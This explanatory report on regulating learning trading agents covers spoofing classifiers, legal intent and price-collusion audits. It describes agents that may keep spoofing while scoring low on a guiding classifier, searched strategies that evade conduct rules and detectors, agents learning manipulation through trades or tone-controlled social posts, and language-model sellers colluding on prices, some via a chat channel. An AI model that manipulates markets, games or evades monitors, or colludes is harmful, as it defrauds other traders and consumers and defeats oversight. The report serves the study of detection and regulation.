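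In the unconstrained learner's row, the score of 0.755 is an average over every bid size Byrd tested, while the profit of $61,764 is an average for bids of 2,500 shares. With bids of 1,500 shares the learner made $120,997 a day, so the guidance may reduce profit by more than the table suggests.

Byrd concludes that the guided agents earned a high profit "without learning to spoof". They made about forty times as much as the fixed honest policy, and their classifier scores were far below the unconstrained learner's.

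### Whether the guided agents stopped spoofing

That conclusion depends on equating spoofing with a high classifier score, as Byrd acknowledges in calling the classifier's quality critical. But the guidance steered the agent away from high scores, so a low score afterwards shows that the guidance affected the score and cannot independently confirm that the agent stopped spoofing.

The other traders' losses are a more independent measure, and they are worrying. Order-book traders lose money when the order book misleads them. On average, they lost $1,654 a day when the honest policy traded and between $84,000 and $86,000 a day when a guided agent traded. The losses with a guided agent were more than fifty times as large as with the honest policy, and over half as large as with the fixed spoofing policy.

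There are at least three possible explanations. The guided agents may still have spoofed occasionally. An agent would average 0.043 if one sequence in 23 scored 1 and the rest scored 0, and the CFTC holds that a single instance can break the law. The agents may have found a form of spoofing that the classifier does not detect. Or they may have found honest ways to profit from bids below the market, which the fixed honest policy never places.

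The unconstrained learner had rare but catastrophic losses, probably from decoy bids that filled by accident. The guided agents had none, which is some evidence that they traded honestly. But an agent that had only become better at cancelling its decoys in time would avoid those losses too.

The kind of evidence used to convict Coscia could help settle the question. If the guided agents were bidding in order to buy, many of their bids should have filled, and a bid's size should have made little difference to its chances of filling. Byrd reports profits and scores but not how often bids filled, overall or by size.

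The multiplier may also be too weak when spoofing is this profitable. The fixed spoofing policy made $48,627 a day with an average score of 0.842. Multiplying that profit by 0.158 leaves about $7,700, still nearly fifteen times the honest policy's profit. The calculation is rough because the classifier scores each sale separately, but it suggests that the score would have to reach about 0.99 before honest trading was as profitable. Enough profit can therefore outweigh reward shaping, just as it can outweigh a penalty.

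### What the classifier learned

Much of the evidence at Coscia's trial concerned order size, because his program treated large and small orders so differently. Size hardly helped Byrd's classifier, since a version that was given only whether each of the twenty actions was an order or a cancellation, without size, price or direction, missed 18 of the 17,000 spoofing sequences and raised 556 false alarms.

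Such a simple test can work only if the spoofer's pattern of ordering and cancelling differs sharply from everyone else's. It probably did in this market, because the background traders followed fixed strategies and none was a dedicated market maker. Market makers quote prices to both buyers and sellers and keep replacing those quotes as the market moves, so they cancel orders constantly and lawfully. A classifier trained without examples of market makers might treat frequent cancelling as a sign of spoofing.

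The agents that the classifier cleared don't rule this out. The fixed honest policy bought at whatever price was available, so it seldom had an order to cancel, and the restricted learner could not cancel at all. Their scores of zero show that the classifier clears traders who rarely or never cancel. A better test would include traders who cancel often for lawful reasons, such as market makers and hedgers.

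The classifier recognised the fixed spoofing policy, which Byrd had written separately from the original spoofer, so it had learned more than one program's exact routine. But both programs ran in the same simulated market, and both bought shares, placed bids below the market price and cancelled those bids after selling.

Results from another simulator show that synthetic spoofing can be easy to detect. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generated artificial trading records containing five kinds of manipulation. They trained logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on 900 labelled records and tested it on 900 others, where it identified spoofing perfectly. Four language models, given a description of each pattern but no labelled examples, scored between 75% and 84% on F1, a measure lowered by both missed cases and false alarms.

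The language models relied partly on traders' names, some of which revealed the trader's role, a clue that a real market would not provide. When Luo and colleagues replaced these names with neutral labels and left the trades unchanged, the models' scores across all five patterns fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. Byrd's classifier was not given names, but if only the spoofer cancels orders in a certain rhythm, that rhythm identifies the spoofer as well as a name would.

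Whoever labels a classifier's training examples also decides legal questions, without having to argue for the answers. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues describe "pinging", in which a fast trader places an order between the best bid and the best offer, with no wish to trade, and cancels it almost at once to discover large hidden orders. They call spoofing illegal and pinging controversial, although the statute's words about intending to cancel seem to fit both. A classifier would have to learn from the labels whether pinging is prohibited. This question did not arise in Byrd's data, because the only manipulative trader was one Byrd had programmed.

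### False alarms when spoofing is rare

Suppose the classifier really had learned to recognise spoofing. As with dark patterns in sales messages, false alarms would still be a problem if violations were rare. If q is the share of spoofing sequences the classifier detects, f the share of honest sequences it wrongly flags, and ρ the share of all sequences that are spoofing, then the share of its alarms that are correct is

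qρ / (qρ + f(1 − ρ))

Here q is almost exactly 1, and f is 36 in about 505,000, or roughly 0.00007.

| Share of sequences that are spoofing | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 3.2%, as in Byrd's data | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 93% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 58% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12% |

In the last row, ten million sequences contain 100 cases of spoofing. The classifier catches nearly all of them but also flags about 710 honest sequences, so only about one alarm in eight is correct. The rate of spoofing in real markets is unknown, and false alarms would probably be more common there than in a simulator with a few fixed types of trader.

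How much this matters depends on who uses the score. A regulator scanning a whole market would spend most of its investigators' time on honest traders. When a designer trains an agent, the base rate is how often that agent spoofs, which may be most of the time if it is unconstrained. A false alarm then reduces the reward for one honest trade. Repeated false alarms on the same lawful strategy do more damage, because the agent will learn to abandon that strategy.

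### Order limits and surveillance

A firm can also put controls around an agent without changing its training. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) built a simulator to measure what such controls prevent and what drawbacks they have. Some of the controls rejected any order that broke a limit, which makes them a simple kind of shield. Others were detectors that examined the trading afterwards and raised alerts.

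The researchers ran 1,680 sessions with two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models had lawful tasks, either buying a set quantity cheaply or acting as a market maker. Neither model triggered a spoofing alert. All the alerts were for self-matches, in which a model's new order traded against one it already had on the book. This happened in 10 of Sonnet's 30 market-making sessions with no limits and no reminder about conduct.

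The order limits removed all these alerts by rejecting any order that would cause a self-match. The alert could no longer occur, whatever orders the model submitted, so its absence doesn't show whether the model had become more careful. The limits also reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills, the quantity it both bought and sold, by about 15%. Most of the rejected orders broke a separate limit on how many prices a trader could quote at once.

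A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced Sonnet's alerts without detectably reducing its fills. The same reminder reduced Haiku's fills and had no detectable benefit, though Haiku had rarely self-matched to begin with.

To test the detectors, the researchers had a program search for trading strategies that benefited from moving the price and did not set off the written conduct rules. It found 24, one for each combination of controls and market conditions. The researchers then tried several detectors on new sessions:

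| Detector | Sessions flagged: strategies found by search | Sessions flagged: large market maker | Sessions flagged: other lawful traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written conduct rules | 0 of 2,400 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Ratio of orders to trades | 1,816 of 2,400 | 22 of 100 | 1 of 400 |
| Learned detector | 2,400 of 2,400 | 15 of 100 | 0 of 400 |

The written rules produced no false alarms but caught no manipulation. The learned detector caught all of it, but the researchers had trained it on strategies of the same general type, so it may not do as well on others. All of its false alarms involved the large market maker, the kind of trader missing from Byrd's market. If 1% of such a trader's sessions were manipulative and the detector caught them all, about one alarm in sixteen would be correct. Using the same detector to train an agent would push the agent away from lawful market making.

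The strategies evaded the rules, but they were less of a threat than this suggests. In nearly all conditions they lost money overall, and the movement in price only reduced the loss. Many also set off alerts when the researchers replaced the simulator's calm prices with real ones. Searching again on real prices brought the alerts back down, but in some conditions most or all of the gain disappeared.

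Nandi and colleagues also found that lawful traders benefit when others react to their orders. In one set of conditions, a patient market maker gained more from these reactions than any strategy the search had found. Because an agent can profit this way without spoofing, the order-book traders' losses in Byrd's market are a reason to inspect the guided agents' orders but do not prove that those agents were spoofing.

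### Manipulation without cancelled orders

Even a perfect spoofing classifier would detect only one form of manipulation. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) studied a simulated market with no order book, so traders cannot place decoy orders. Each purchase raises the price and each sale lowers it, but a large trade moves the price less than the same quantity split into small trades. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases, sell everything in one large trade, and profit on average.

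An agent trained for 500 episodes, without being told how trades affected prices, learned to buy for twenty steps and sell at the last one. When price swings were small or moderate, it made a statistically significant profit over 1,000 test runs. With moderate swings, it also outperformed a method that was given the correct form of the market model but had to estimate its parameters, even when that method had ten times as much data.

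However, the agent made no significant profit when price swings were as large as those the researchers estimated from Microsoft's shares. The reward may also have steered the agent towards the strategy, because it favours buying at each step, and when the researchers reversed its sign, the agent sold first instead. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than Byrd's that the pursuit of profit alone leads an agent to manipulate. Still, the strategy consists only of real trades, so a classifier that detects suspicious cancellations would miss it.

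The manipulation can also happen outside the market, for example in social media posts, which a record of the agent's orders would not include. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a learning agent control over the tone of posts that a language model wrote. Another program read the posts and traded on their sentiment. The agent's only goal was to increase the value of its portfolio, and it was not told what its control over tone did. Its average profit was 50% higher than when it could not post, and the other program did worse. Byrd measured this on the same hours of data the agent had trained on, so the size of the effect may not carry over to new days.

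In 2022, Byrd recommended that firms guide their agents with several classifiers, one for each kind of misconduct, and that regulators consider requiring this. In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) propose placing such classifiers at three levels. One would monitor each agent, another would check all of a firm's trading for agents that spoof together, and regulators would run a third across firms and refer suspicious patterns to human investigators. This would catch some spoofing that monitoring each agent separately would miss, since a group of agents can divide a spoof so that no single agent's orders look suspicious. But each classifier would need labelled examples, which people can supply only for conduct they already recognise as manipulation.

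## Intent in the spoofing ban: can a trained agent have it?

Byrd's classifier assessed patterns of orders, but the definition of spoofing in the U.S. Code (2024) depends on a state of mind, the "intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The CFTC still enforces the ban. In May 2026, a Treasury futures trader agreed to pay $200,000 to settle allegations of about 50 instances of spoofing in 2019, according to Orrick's *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged 'spoofing' in Treasury futures market* (2026).

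The same subsection contains three bans, each with a different mental element. The CFTC applies the first, on "violating" bids and offers, regardless of intent. The second covers intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading during the closing period, when the exchange sets the settlement price. The third, on spoofing, requires a degree of intent "beyond recklessness".

### Identical orders that differ in law

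Suppose two traders each offer five contracts slightly above the market and bid for 500 slightly below it. The price rises, the five contracts sell, and both traders cancel the large bid a second later. The first is a market maker who was willing to buy the 500 contracts but cancelled when the price moved away from her bid. The second planned, before he placed the bid, to cancel it once the five contracts sold. The exchange's records of the two are identical, but only the second trader was spoofing.

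The relevant intent is the trader's intent when placing the order. The Hedge Fund Journal's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* explains how the court in Coscia's case distinguished spoofing from lawful conditional orders, such as fill-or-kill orders, which the exchange cancels unless it can fill them completely at once. Ripple, the judge who wrote the opinion, lists three events that made Coscia's program cancel its large orders: a short time passed, the small orders filled completely, or the large orders began to fill. The last is the most revealing because, unlike a fill-or-kill condition, it led the program to cancel orders just as they were being filled.

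Prosecutors also relied on testimony. Coscia's programmer testified that Coscia wanted the program to act "like a decoy". In *United States v. Smith* (2025), which involved three former JPMorgan traders, colleagues testified that the defendants had taught them to spoof. Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* adds that the defendants became angry when somebody accepted a decoy order before they could cancel it. Prosecutors may find no such testimony about a learning agent, because its designers may never have thought of decoys.

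Coscia argued that his intent was not tangibly different from that of other high-frequency traders, who cancel 98% of their orders. The court rejected this argument because someone whose own conduct is clearly forbidden cannot complain that the law is vague for others. A designer cannot learn from this reasoning where the boundary lies.

### The legal grades of intent

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) sets out the grades of intent in English and American criminal law. In the table, a trader bids for 500 contracts and cancels the bid before it has completely filled.

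| Grade | What it requires | The trader's state of mind | Spoofing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | The result is the person's purpose, or a necessary means to it | She bids to push the price up and plans to cancel before anyone sells to her | Yes |
| Oblique intent | The person knows that the result is practically certain, but it is not the purpose | She needs 100 contracts, bids for 500 to be sure of getting them, and knows she will cancel the rest | Probably not, if she acts in good faith |
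| Recklessness | The person knowingly takes a substantial and unjustifiable risk | She knows her software often cancels bids by mistake, and uses it anyway | No |
| Negligence | The person overlooks a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | She never tested the software, and it cancels the bid by mistake | No |

Oblique intent is the difficult grade. In English law it can be enough for murder, as when someone bombs an aircraft for the insurance money, knowing the passengers will die. The CFTC's phrase "beyond recklessness" could include it. But the CFTC also permits good-faith cancellations, and the trader who needs 100 contracts would rely on that permission.

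Direct intent includes the means to an end. Ashton cites a case in which a court found that a defendant who bribed a mayor intended to corrupt a public official, even though the defendant's aim was to expose corruption. A spoofer who cares only about profit therefore also intends the cancellations that the profit depends on.

Spoofing is what the lawyer Yavar Bathaee calls a "basis intent" offence, because the reason for the act makes it wrongful. Cancelling a large bid without the forbidden intent is ordinary trading, whereas killing someone without intent is often still a lesser offence. So if an agent cannot have intent, and nobody behind it has any either, its decoy orders are lawful under this ban however much other traders lose.

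Designers cannot copy an official formula for intent, because English judges avoid defining it and leave it to the jury's good sense.

### Ashton's definition: foresight and aim

Under Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends a result x through an action a if it meets four conditions:

1. It could have acted differently.
2. It can observe or infer x.
3. By its own estimate, a can foreseeably cause x.
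4. It aims at x, or it had an alternative that it estimated was less likely to cause x.

The result need not be likely. An assassin who fires from very far away and happens to hit still intended to hit.

Ashton's definition of ulterior intent also matters, because spoofing concerns something the trader will do later. Under this definition, an agent placing a bid must foresee a situation in which it would intentionally cancel, and be committed to cancelling if that situation arises. Commitment is hard to prove in people, who change their minds, but easier to prove in an agent whose training has ended, because its policy is fixed.

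If an agent places large bids as decoys, cancels 98% of them, and can predict that it will do so, it meets all these conditions. But so does an honest market-making agent with the same cancellation rate, because it also foresees situations in which it will cancel and could have made cancellation less likely by not bidding.

The second half of condition 4 causes this problem. Ashton includes it because courts infer people's aims from their choices, but concedes that, as a control on behaviour, it might prevent a very safe self-driving car from ever leaving the garage. Without that half, the designer has to start from the agent's actual aim, profit, and ask what was necessary to achieve it. A decoy agent needs to cancel its orders because otherwise it might have to buy hundreds of contracts at a price it has inflated, whereas a market maker profits when its bids fill. This separates the two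 agents, but only if somebody can show where each agent's profit came from.

### Ward and colleagues' definition: the reason for acting

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intent by asking what would have made the agent act differently. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If the insurance were certain to pay anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends the payment. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it. The definition covers only direct intent, so it excludes side effects, even those the agent knew were certain.

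The subjective version uses the agent's own beliefs about cause and effect. Let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative, U the agent's total utility and Y a set of outcomes. Slightly simplified, the agent intends the outcomes in Y if some alternative satisfies

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The last requirement keeps side effects out. The full definition also limits Y to the circumstances in which the agent's choice made a difference.

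Ignoring discounting, suppose that spoofing earns 10 and an honest sale earns 4, as in the earlier example. If the price were certain to rise anyway, the honest sale would also earn 10. The inequality therefore holds, so the spoofing agent intends to raise the price.

An observer can test for intent to cancel by comparing the spoofing agent with one that places the same decoys but never cancels. The second agent also earns 10 from its sale, but it loses an average of 8 on contracts it is forced to buy, leaving 2. If something else were certain to cancel its bids, it would keep the full 10, so the spoofing agent also intends to cancel. The observer could not have found this by comparing the agent with an honest seller, who has no large bids to cancel. So the result depends partly on which alternatives the observer includes.

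The honest market maker also intends to cancel under this definition, because it withdraws outdated bids to avoid losses and would not need to if something else were certain to withdraw them. Only the decoy agent intends the price rise. If the rise were guaranteed, the decoy agent would have no reason to bid, but the market maker would still want to buy. The formal test therefore identifies a spoofer by the intent to move the price, whereas the statute refers to the intent to cancel, and the CFTC declined to require manipulative intent as well.

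In the behavioural version, the observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. This does not require access to the agent's beliefs or utilities. Ward and colleagues prove that both versions give the same answer if the agent always finds the best policy after an outcome is guaranteed, and switches policies only when it gains by doing so.

They apply the behavioural version to CoinRun, a video game. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not by itself the reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course to collect them.

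The test can give misleading results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or led GPT-4 to prioritise being harmless over being helpful. A trading agent might likewise change its behaviour because a guaranteed price rise makes the market look unfamiliar.

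A spoofing agent whose policy no longer changes after training could also pass the test, because it may keep placing decoys even when the price is certain to rise without them. Retraining it in the altered market would show whether decoys are still profitable, but that tests the training process rather than the policy in use.

### Agents that do not predict anything

Model-free agents pose a more basic problem because, as Ashton pointed out, they have no explicit foresight for a legal test to examine. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) argues that these agents can still show a simple kind of intention. The paper compares this intention to "System 1", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking.

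Their argument starts from the legal philosopher Antony Duff's account, in which a person acts with the intention of causing X if they want X, believe the act might cause X, and act because of that belief. The reward function supplies something like a want. If placing decoys led to profit during training, the agent became more likely to place them. The policy then stores the connection between decoys and profit, and the agent acts on it much as a person acts on a belief.

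Ashton and Franklin admit that this may be "stretching belief too far". A policy can be shaped by past successes without representing that a bid will raise the price. They reply that people also act intentionally out of habit, without deliberating each time. However, the philosopher they cite for this, Markus Schlosser, requires a conscious intention, either at the time or in the past. A driver who changes gear without thinking first learned to do it deliberately, but a model-free agent never went through a deliberate stage. The comparison with habit therefore doesn't answer the objection about belief.

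A more promising idea is Duff's test of failure, under which people intend an effect if they would see their action as a failure without it. Many reinforcement learning agents have a value function, V(s), which estimates future reward from state s. Ashton and Franklin suggest using it to look for disappointment. If V falls sharply whenever someone accepts one of the agent's large bids, the agent was probably not bidding in order to buy. Such a drop would resemble the evidence that the JPMorgan traders became angry when their decoys filled.

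It would be weak evidence on its own, because an honest market maker's bids often fill just before the price drops, and its V may then fall too. V also estimates reward without recording what causes it. Ashton and Franklin conclude that a model-free agent may count as intentional only when taken together with the environment that trained it. An investigator would then need the simulator or training data as well as the trading records.

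### Testing purpose by experiment

Designers could use these definitions to test a policy before deployment. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) proposes a procedure based on two numbers. Let P be the probability that the agent's policy brings about an outcome, and P_min and P_max the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could achieve. The agent's scope of agency is

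σ = P_max − P_min

and its intention quotient is

ρ = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

If σ is too small, the agent had too little influence for anyone to draw a conclusion. Otherwise, a high ρ is evidence of intent and a low ρ is evidence against it. If ρ falls in between, the program generates similar situations, averages the results, and repeats until the evidence is sufficient or the program reaches a limit.

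The choice of outcome matters as much here as it did for Ward and colleagues. If the alternative policies range from never to always cancelling, an honest market maker that cancels 98% of its bids has a ρ of 0.98 for "the bid is cancelled". A designer could instead hide the agent's large bids from the other simulated traders and retrain it. An agent trying to buy would still have a reason to place those bids, but they would no longer work as decoys.

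Repeating such experiments for each new version is expensive, and they require a simulator in which other traders react realistically. The test could also forbid some honest trading. Suppose a trader wants to buy 500 contracts but also hopes that her bid will raise the price of contracts she already holds. Ward and colleagues' definition allows for several reasons at once, so she may intend both the purchase and the price rise. A rule against any intended price rise would forbid her bid even though she is willing to have it filled.

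### Replacing intent with effect

A designer can avoid the question of intent by basing the penalty on effects, for example by setting it equal to the price movement caused by bids that the agent later cancels. Effects are much easier to use in training than intent, because a simulator can rerun the same moment without the bid and measure the difference in price. Legislators can also write effects into a prohibition, as the EU did with the words "objective or effect" in its AI Act.

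But many honest orders have the same effects as decoys. A large bid that reflects real demand may raise the price, and the trader may have good reason to cancel it when news arrives. A strict limit on effects would forbid that bid, as well as hedgers' oversized orders. Market makers might respond by quoting smaller quantities, which would make trading more expensive for everyone else. Even in the closing period, where recklessness is enough, the CFTC does not treat a substantial effect on the settlement price as a violation by itself. A limit on effects would also miss decoys that fail to move the price, which can still be spoofing.

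These drawbacks are a stronger objection to changing the law than to using the measure in training, because a firm can choose to give up some lawful trades, while a new prohibition would force every trader to give them up.

### Looking to the people behind the agent

The statute applies to "any person", so in practice a regulator has to find a person or company to hold responsible. This was easy in Coscia's case because he had ordered a program that used decoys. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to the design of an algorithm, counting an outcome as intentional if the algorithm was structured as it was in order to cause that outcome. But a developer who asks only for profit, and whose agent discovers decoys by itself, did not structure the algorithm to produce decoys.

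The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a related question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which Ashton discusses. A trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at the exchange left it without market data. Its programmer had chosen that price nine months earlier as a precaution. The program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the court examined what the programmer had known when writing it. Nobody proved that he knew other traders would accept the price only by mistake, so the trades stood. A trained policy can also be deterministic, but no programmer chose its individual responses.

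Accomplice liability does not fill this gap, because it normally requires someone else to have committed a crime, and software cannot commit one. Requiring intent from the developers forbids little honest conduct but leaves much learned spoofing unpunished. Lowering the requirement to recklessness or negligence would catch more of it, but might also discourage developers of honest market-making agents, who would have to show that they had tested thoroughly for misconduct that closely resembles lawful trading.

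What a firm discovers about its agent after training may matter more than the original instructions. Suppose a test shows that the agent bids heavily when other traders can see its bids, but learns to stop when they cannot. If the firm deploys the agent anyway, it will struggle to claim that it did not know what the bids were for. Skipping the test is also risky, because courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

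## Price collusion: a statistical test in place of a legal concept

The law against price-fixing depends on whether several sellers agreed. For agents that learn by trial and error, agreement is as hard to establish as the intent that the spoofing ban depends on. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical test of each seller's own pricing records, which requires no finding about agreement.

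### Agreement and parallel prices

Suppose the owners of two petrol stations meet and agree to charge $2 a litre. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes that agreement illegal in the US, whatever its effect. Now suppose the owners never speak, but each expects the other to match any price cut, so both keep charging $2. Economists call this tacit collusion. It is generally lawful in the US and Europe, even though customers pay the same $2. American courts will infer an agreement from parallel prices only if other evidence tends to rule out independent decisions.

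Courts tolerate tacit collusion partly because they cannot see how to forbid it. In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, asked how a court could make a firm ignore its rivals' probable responses when setting prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2018) give two further reasons in a working paper on pricing algorithms. Regulators have regarded tacit collusion as almost impossible to achieve, and hard to detect if it did happen. Strict enforcement would then punish many innocent firms and catch few guilty ones.

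### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), the published version of that study, weakened the belief that tacit collusion is almost impossible. The researchers simulated a market in which two sellers each used Q-learning, the method Byrd later used for trading. Each seller chose among 15 prices and remembered only what both had charged in the previous period. Each therefore had 225 possible states and 3,375 values to learn, which took roughly a million periods. The sellers could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude.

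With the study's demand formula and a cost of 1 per unit, the profits work out as follows:

| Prices | Profit per period |
|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 0.223 each |
| Both charge 1.93, the monopoly price | 0.337 each |
| One charges 1.66 while the other stays at 1.93 | 0.412 and 0.201 |

A seller that undercuts the monopoly price gains about 0.07 in that period. If its rival responds with competitive prices, the seller then loses about 0.11 in each period of the resulting price war. The threat of a short price war can therefore keep both prices high.

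The Q-learning sellers learned to behave this way, punishing each other for a limited time after a price cut and then gradually raising prices again. On average, two sellers ended up 85% of the way from competitive to monopoly profits, three sellers 64% and four sellers 56%. In laboratory experiments without communication, three human sellers typically set prices close to the competitive level, and four or more compete even harder.

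Other economists doubt that the simulations prove collusion, because algorithms that have failed to learn the competitive price can also charge high prices. But Hartline and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that found prices rose substantially once both stations in a two-station market had adopted pricing algorithms.

Language models remove the need for a million periods of training, which had also made the threat look remote. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 sellers in the same kind of market for 300 periods and told them to maximise long-run profit. Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. One version mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The other instead repeated the importance of profit, and led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. The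 main result also held with GPT-5.2.

The researchers then replaced some sellers' written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the next price by 0.039 on average, so planning to avoid price wars was one cause of the high prices, though the effect was small.

How a firm deploys the model also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), sellers that saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose a price every period kept prices high, even when their products were identical. Sellers that saw a summary of their own profits and updated their pricing only every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

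Some language models leave evidence of an agreement. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, models with access to an optional chat channel used it to agree on minimum prices. Without the channel, there may be no messages for a court to read.

### Regret and calibrated regret

Hartline and colleagues start from the idea that a seller is competing if it charges the best price available given what its rivals are charging. Regret measures how far it falls short. In round t, a seller with cost c that charges p earns

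uₜ(p) = (p − c) × xₜ(p)

where xₜ(p) is the quantity it would sell at that price. Its best-in-hindsight regret compares the prices it charged, pₜ, with the best single price:

max over p of (1/T) Σₜ [ uₜ(p) − uₜ(pₜ) ]

Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, allows a different replacement for each price the seller used:

max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [ uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ) ]

Here σ is a list of swaps, such as "whenever you charged $6, charge $5 instead". Suppose a seller with a cost of $1 faces equal numbers of quiet and busy days, and its rival charges $6 on busy days.

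| Price | Units sold on a quiet day | Profit | Units sold on a busy day | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 10 | $20 | 20 | $40 |
| $5 | 0 | $0 | 16 | $64 |
| $6 | 0 | $0 | 10 | $50 |

The seller charges $3 on quiet days and matches its rival's $6 on busy days, for an average profit of $35 a day. The best single price, $5, would have averaged $32, so the seller's best-in-hindsight regret is −$3, meaning it earned more than any single price would have. But changing every $6 to $5 would have earned $14 more on each busy day. Half the days are busy, so its calibrated regret is $7 a day.

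The seller earned enough from knowing which days are busy to hide the effect of matching its rival. Hartline and colleagues use a similar example to argue for calibrated regret. It lets sellers respond to information about demand, even if rivals have the same information and their prices move together, but requires them to make the best use of that information.

Regret includes the profit a seller could have gained by cutting its price, but not the losses from any later retaliation. In Calvano and colleagues' market, two sellers who always charge the monopoly price each have a regret of about 0.07 per period, compared with zero if they always charge the competitive price.

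### What the audit needs and what it guarantees

For each round, the seller must record the probability it gave to each possible price, the price it actually drew and the quantity it sold. The regulator also needs a plausible range for the seller's cost, but not the source code or the rivals' prices. A neural network's code reveals little about how it will behave, and a firm could design an algorithm to behave well only in a regulator's laboratory, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests.

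The regulator must estimate what the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. Suppose the seller charges $5 on 5% of busy days and sells 16 units each time. The test records 16 ÷ 0.05 = 320 units on those days and zero on the other busy days, so the average across all busy days is 16, the correct figure. This works only if the seller sometimes charges every price. An algorithm that doesn't can be modified to pick a random price a small share of the time.

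The regulator sets a target regret r. At a chosen confidence level, a seller passes if it has explored enough and its regret is at most r, and fails if its regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost. If all sellers' calibrated regret shrinks to zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game. In such an equilibrium, no seller could gain by replacing any of its prices, so no high price depends on the threat of a price war.

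The amount of data is a serious obstacle. With k price levels, a maximum price p̄, a minimum probability π for each price and an error rate α, the number of rounds that guarantees a reliable verdict is

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k p̄ / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

With ten price levels up to $1, sales of at most one unit per round, a 1% minimum probability for each price, a 5% error rate and a target regret of one cent, the formula gives about 170 billion rounds. Even a seller with no measured regret would need about 42 billion, because the test adds a margin for error before comparing the result with the threshold.

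Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, concede that the requirement is large and that the method best suits online markets with very frequent sales. Their refinement addresses a different problem, the need to try every price. A shop may have good reasons never to charge some prices, such as preferring $2.99 to $3.00. The refined test uses a measure they call pessimistic calibrated regret, which assumes the worst about each untried price, that it would have sold as much as the next lower price the seller did try. A shop that charges $2.99 therefore adds almost nothing to its regret by skipping $3.00.

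Suppose the seller in the table sometimes tries $3 on busy days but never $5. The test then assumes that $5 would also have sold 20 units, for a profit of $80, and estimates the regret at about $15 instead of $7. A seller therefore worsens its own result by avoiding the prices that would expose it.

The refinement also lets a regulator estimate the probabilities from how often the seller charged each price over a period, provided the algorithm changes slowly. That would help with a language model that outputs only a price, but Bichler and colleagues found that such models adapt quickly.

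The refinement does not solve the problem of unknown costs. If the regulator in the example considers any cost from $1 to $3 plausible, it must use the one most favourable to the seller. At a cost of $3, changing $6 to $5 gains only $2 on busy days, so the regret falls from $7 to $1. Assuming a higher cost also lowered the estimated regret in a simulation by Hartline and colleagues, where two Q-learning sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. One seller had an estimated regret of 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, that seller would pass the test if the regulator considered 0.3 plausible.

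### Training only with low-regret algorithms

A designer can make the test a design constraint, without waiting for an audit, by using only learning algorithms with a proven limit on calibrated regret. This restricts how the agent learns, so it needs no classifier and no penalty for suspected collusion.

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes how to build an algorithm with low calibrated regret. The construction can start with exponential weights, a simple method that charges a price more often the more profit that price would have earned so far. If the seller learns each round what every price would have earned, the method's best-in-hindsight regret after n rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / n), where k is the number of prices and h is the largest possible profit in a round. With ten prices and 10,000 rounds, that is about 3% of h. A standard conversion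 then runs a separate copy of the method for each price. Each copy learns what would have been better in the rounds when the seller charged that price, and together the copies keep calibrated regret low.

The separate records also make the seller harder to manipulate. A learner that relies on one running total can keep charging a price because that price was profitable long ago. Hartline and colleagues' 2025 paper constructs a market in which a rival exploits this to raise such a learner's prices above the competitive level for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would in competition, and both would pass a test of best-in-hindsight regret.

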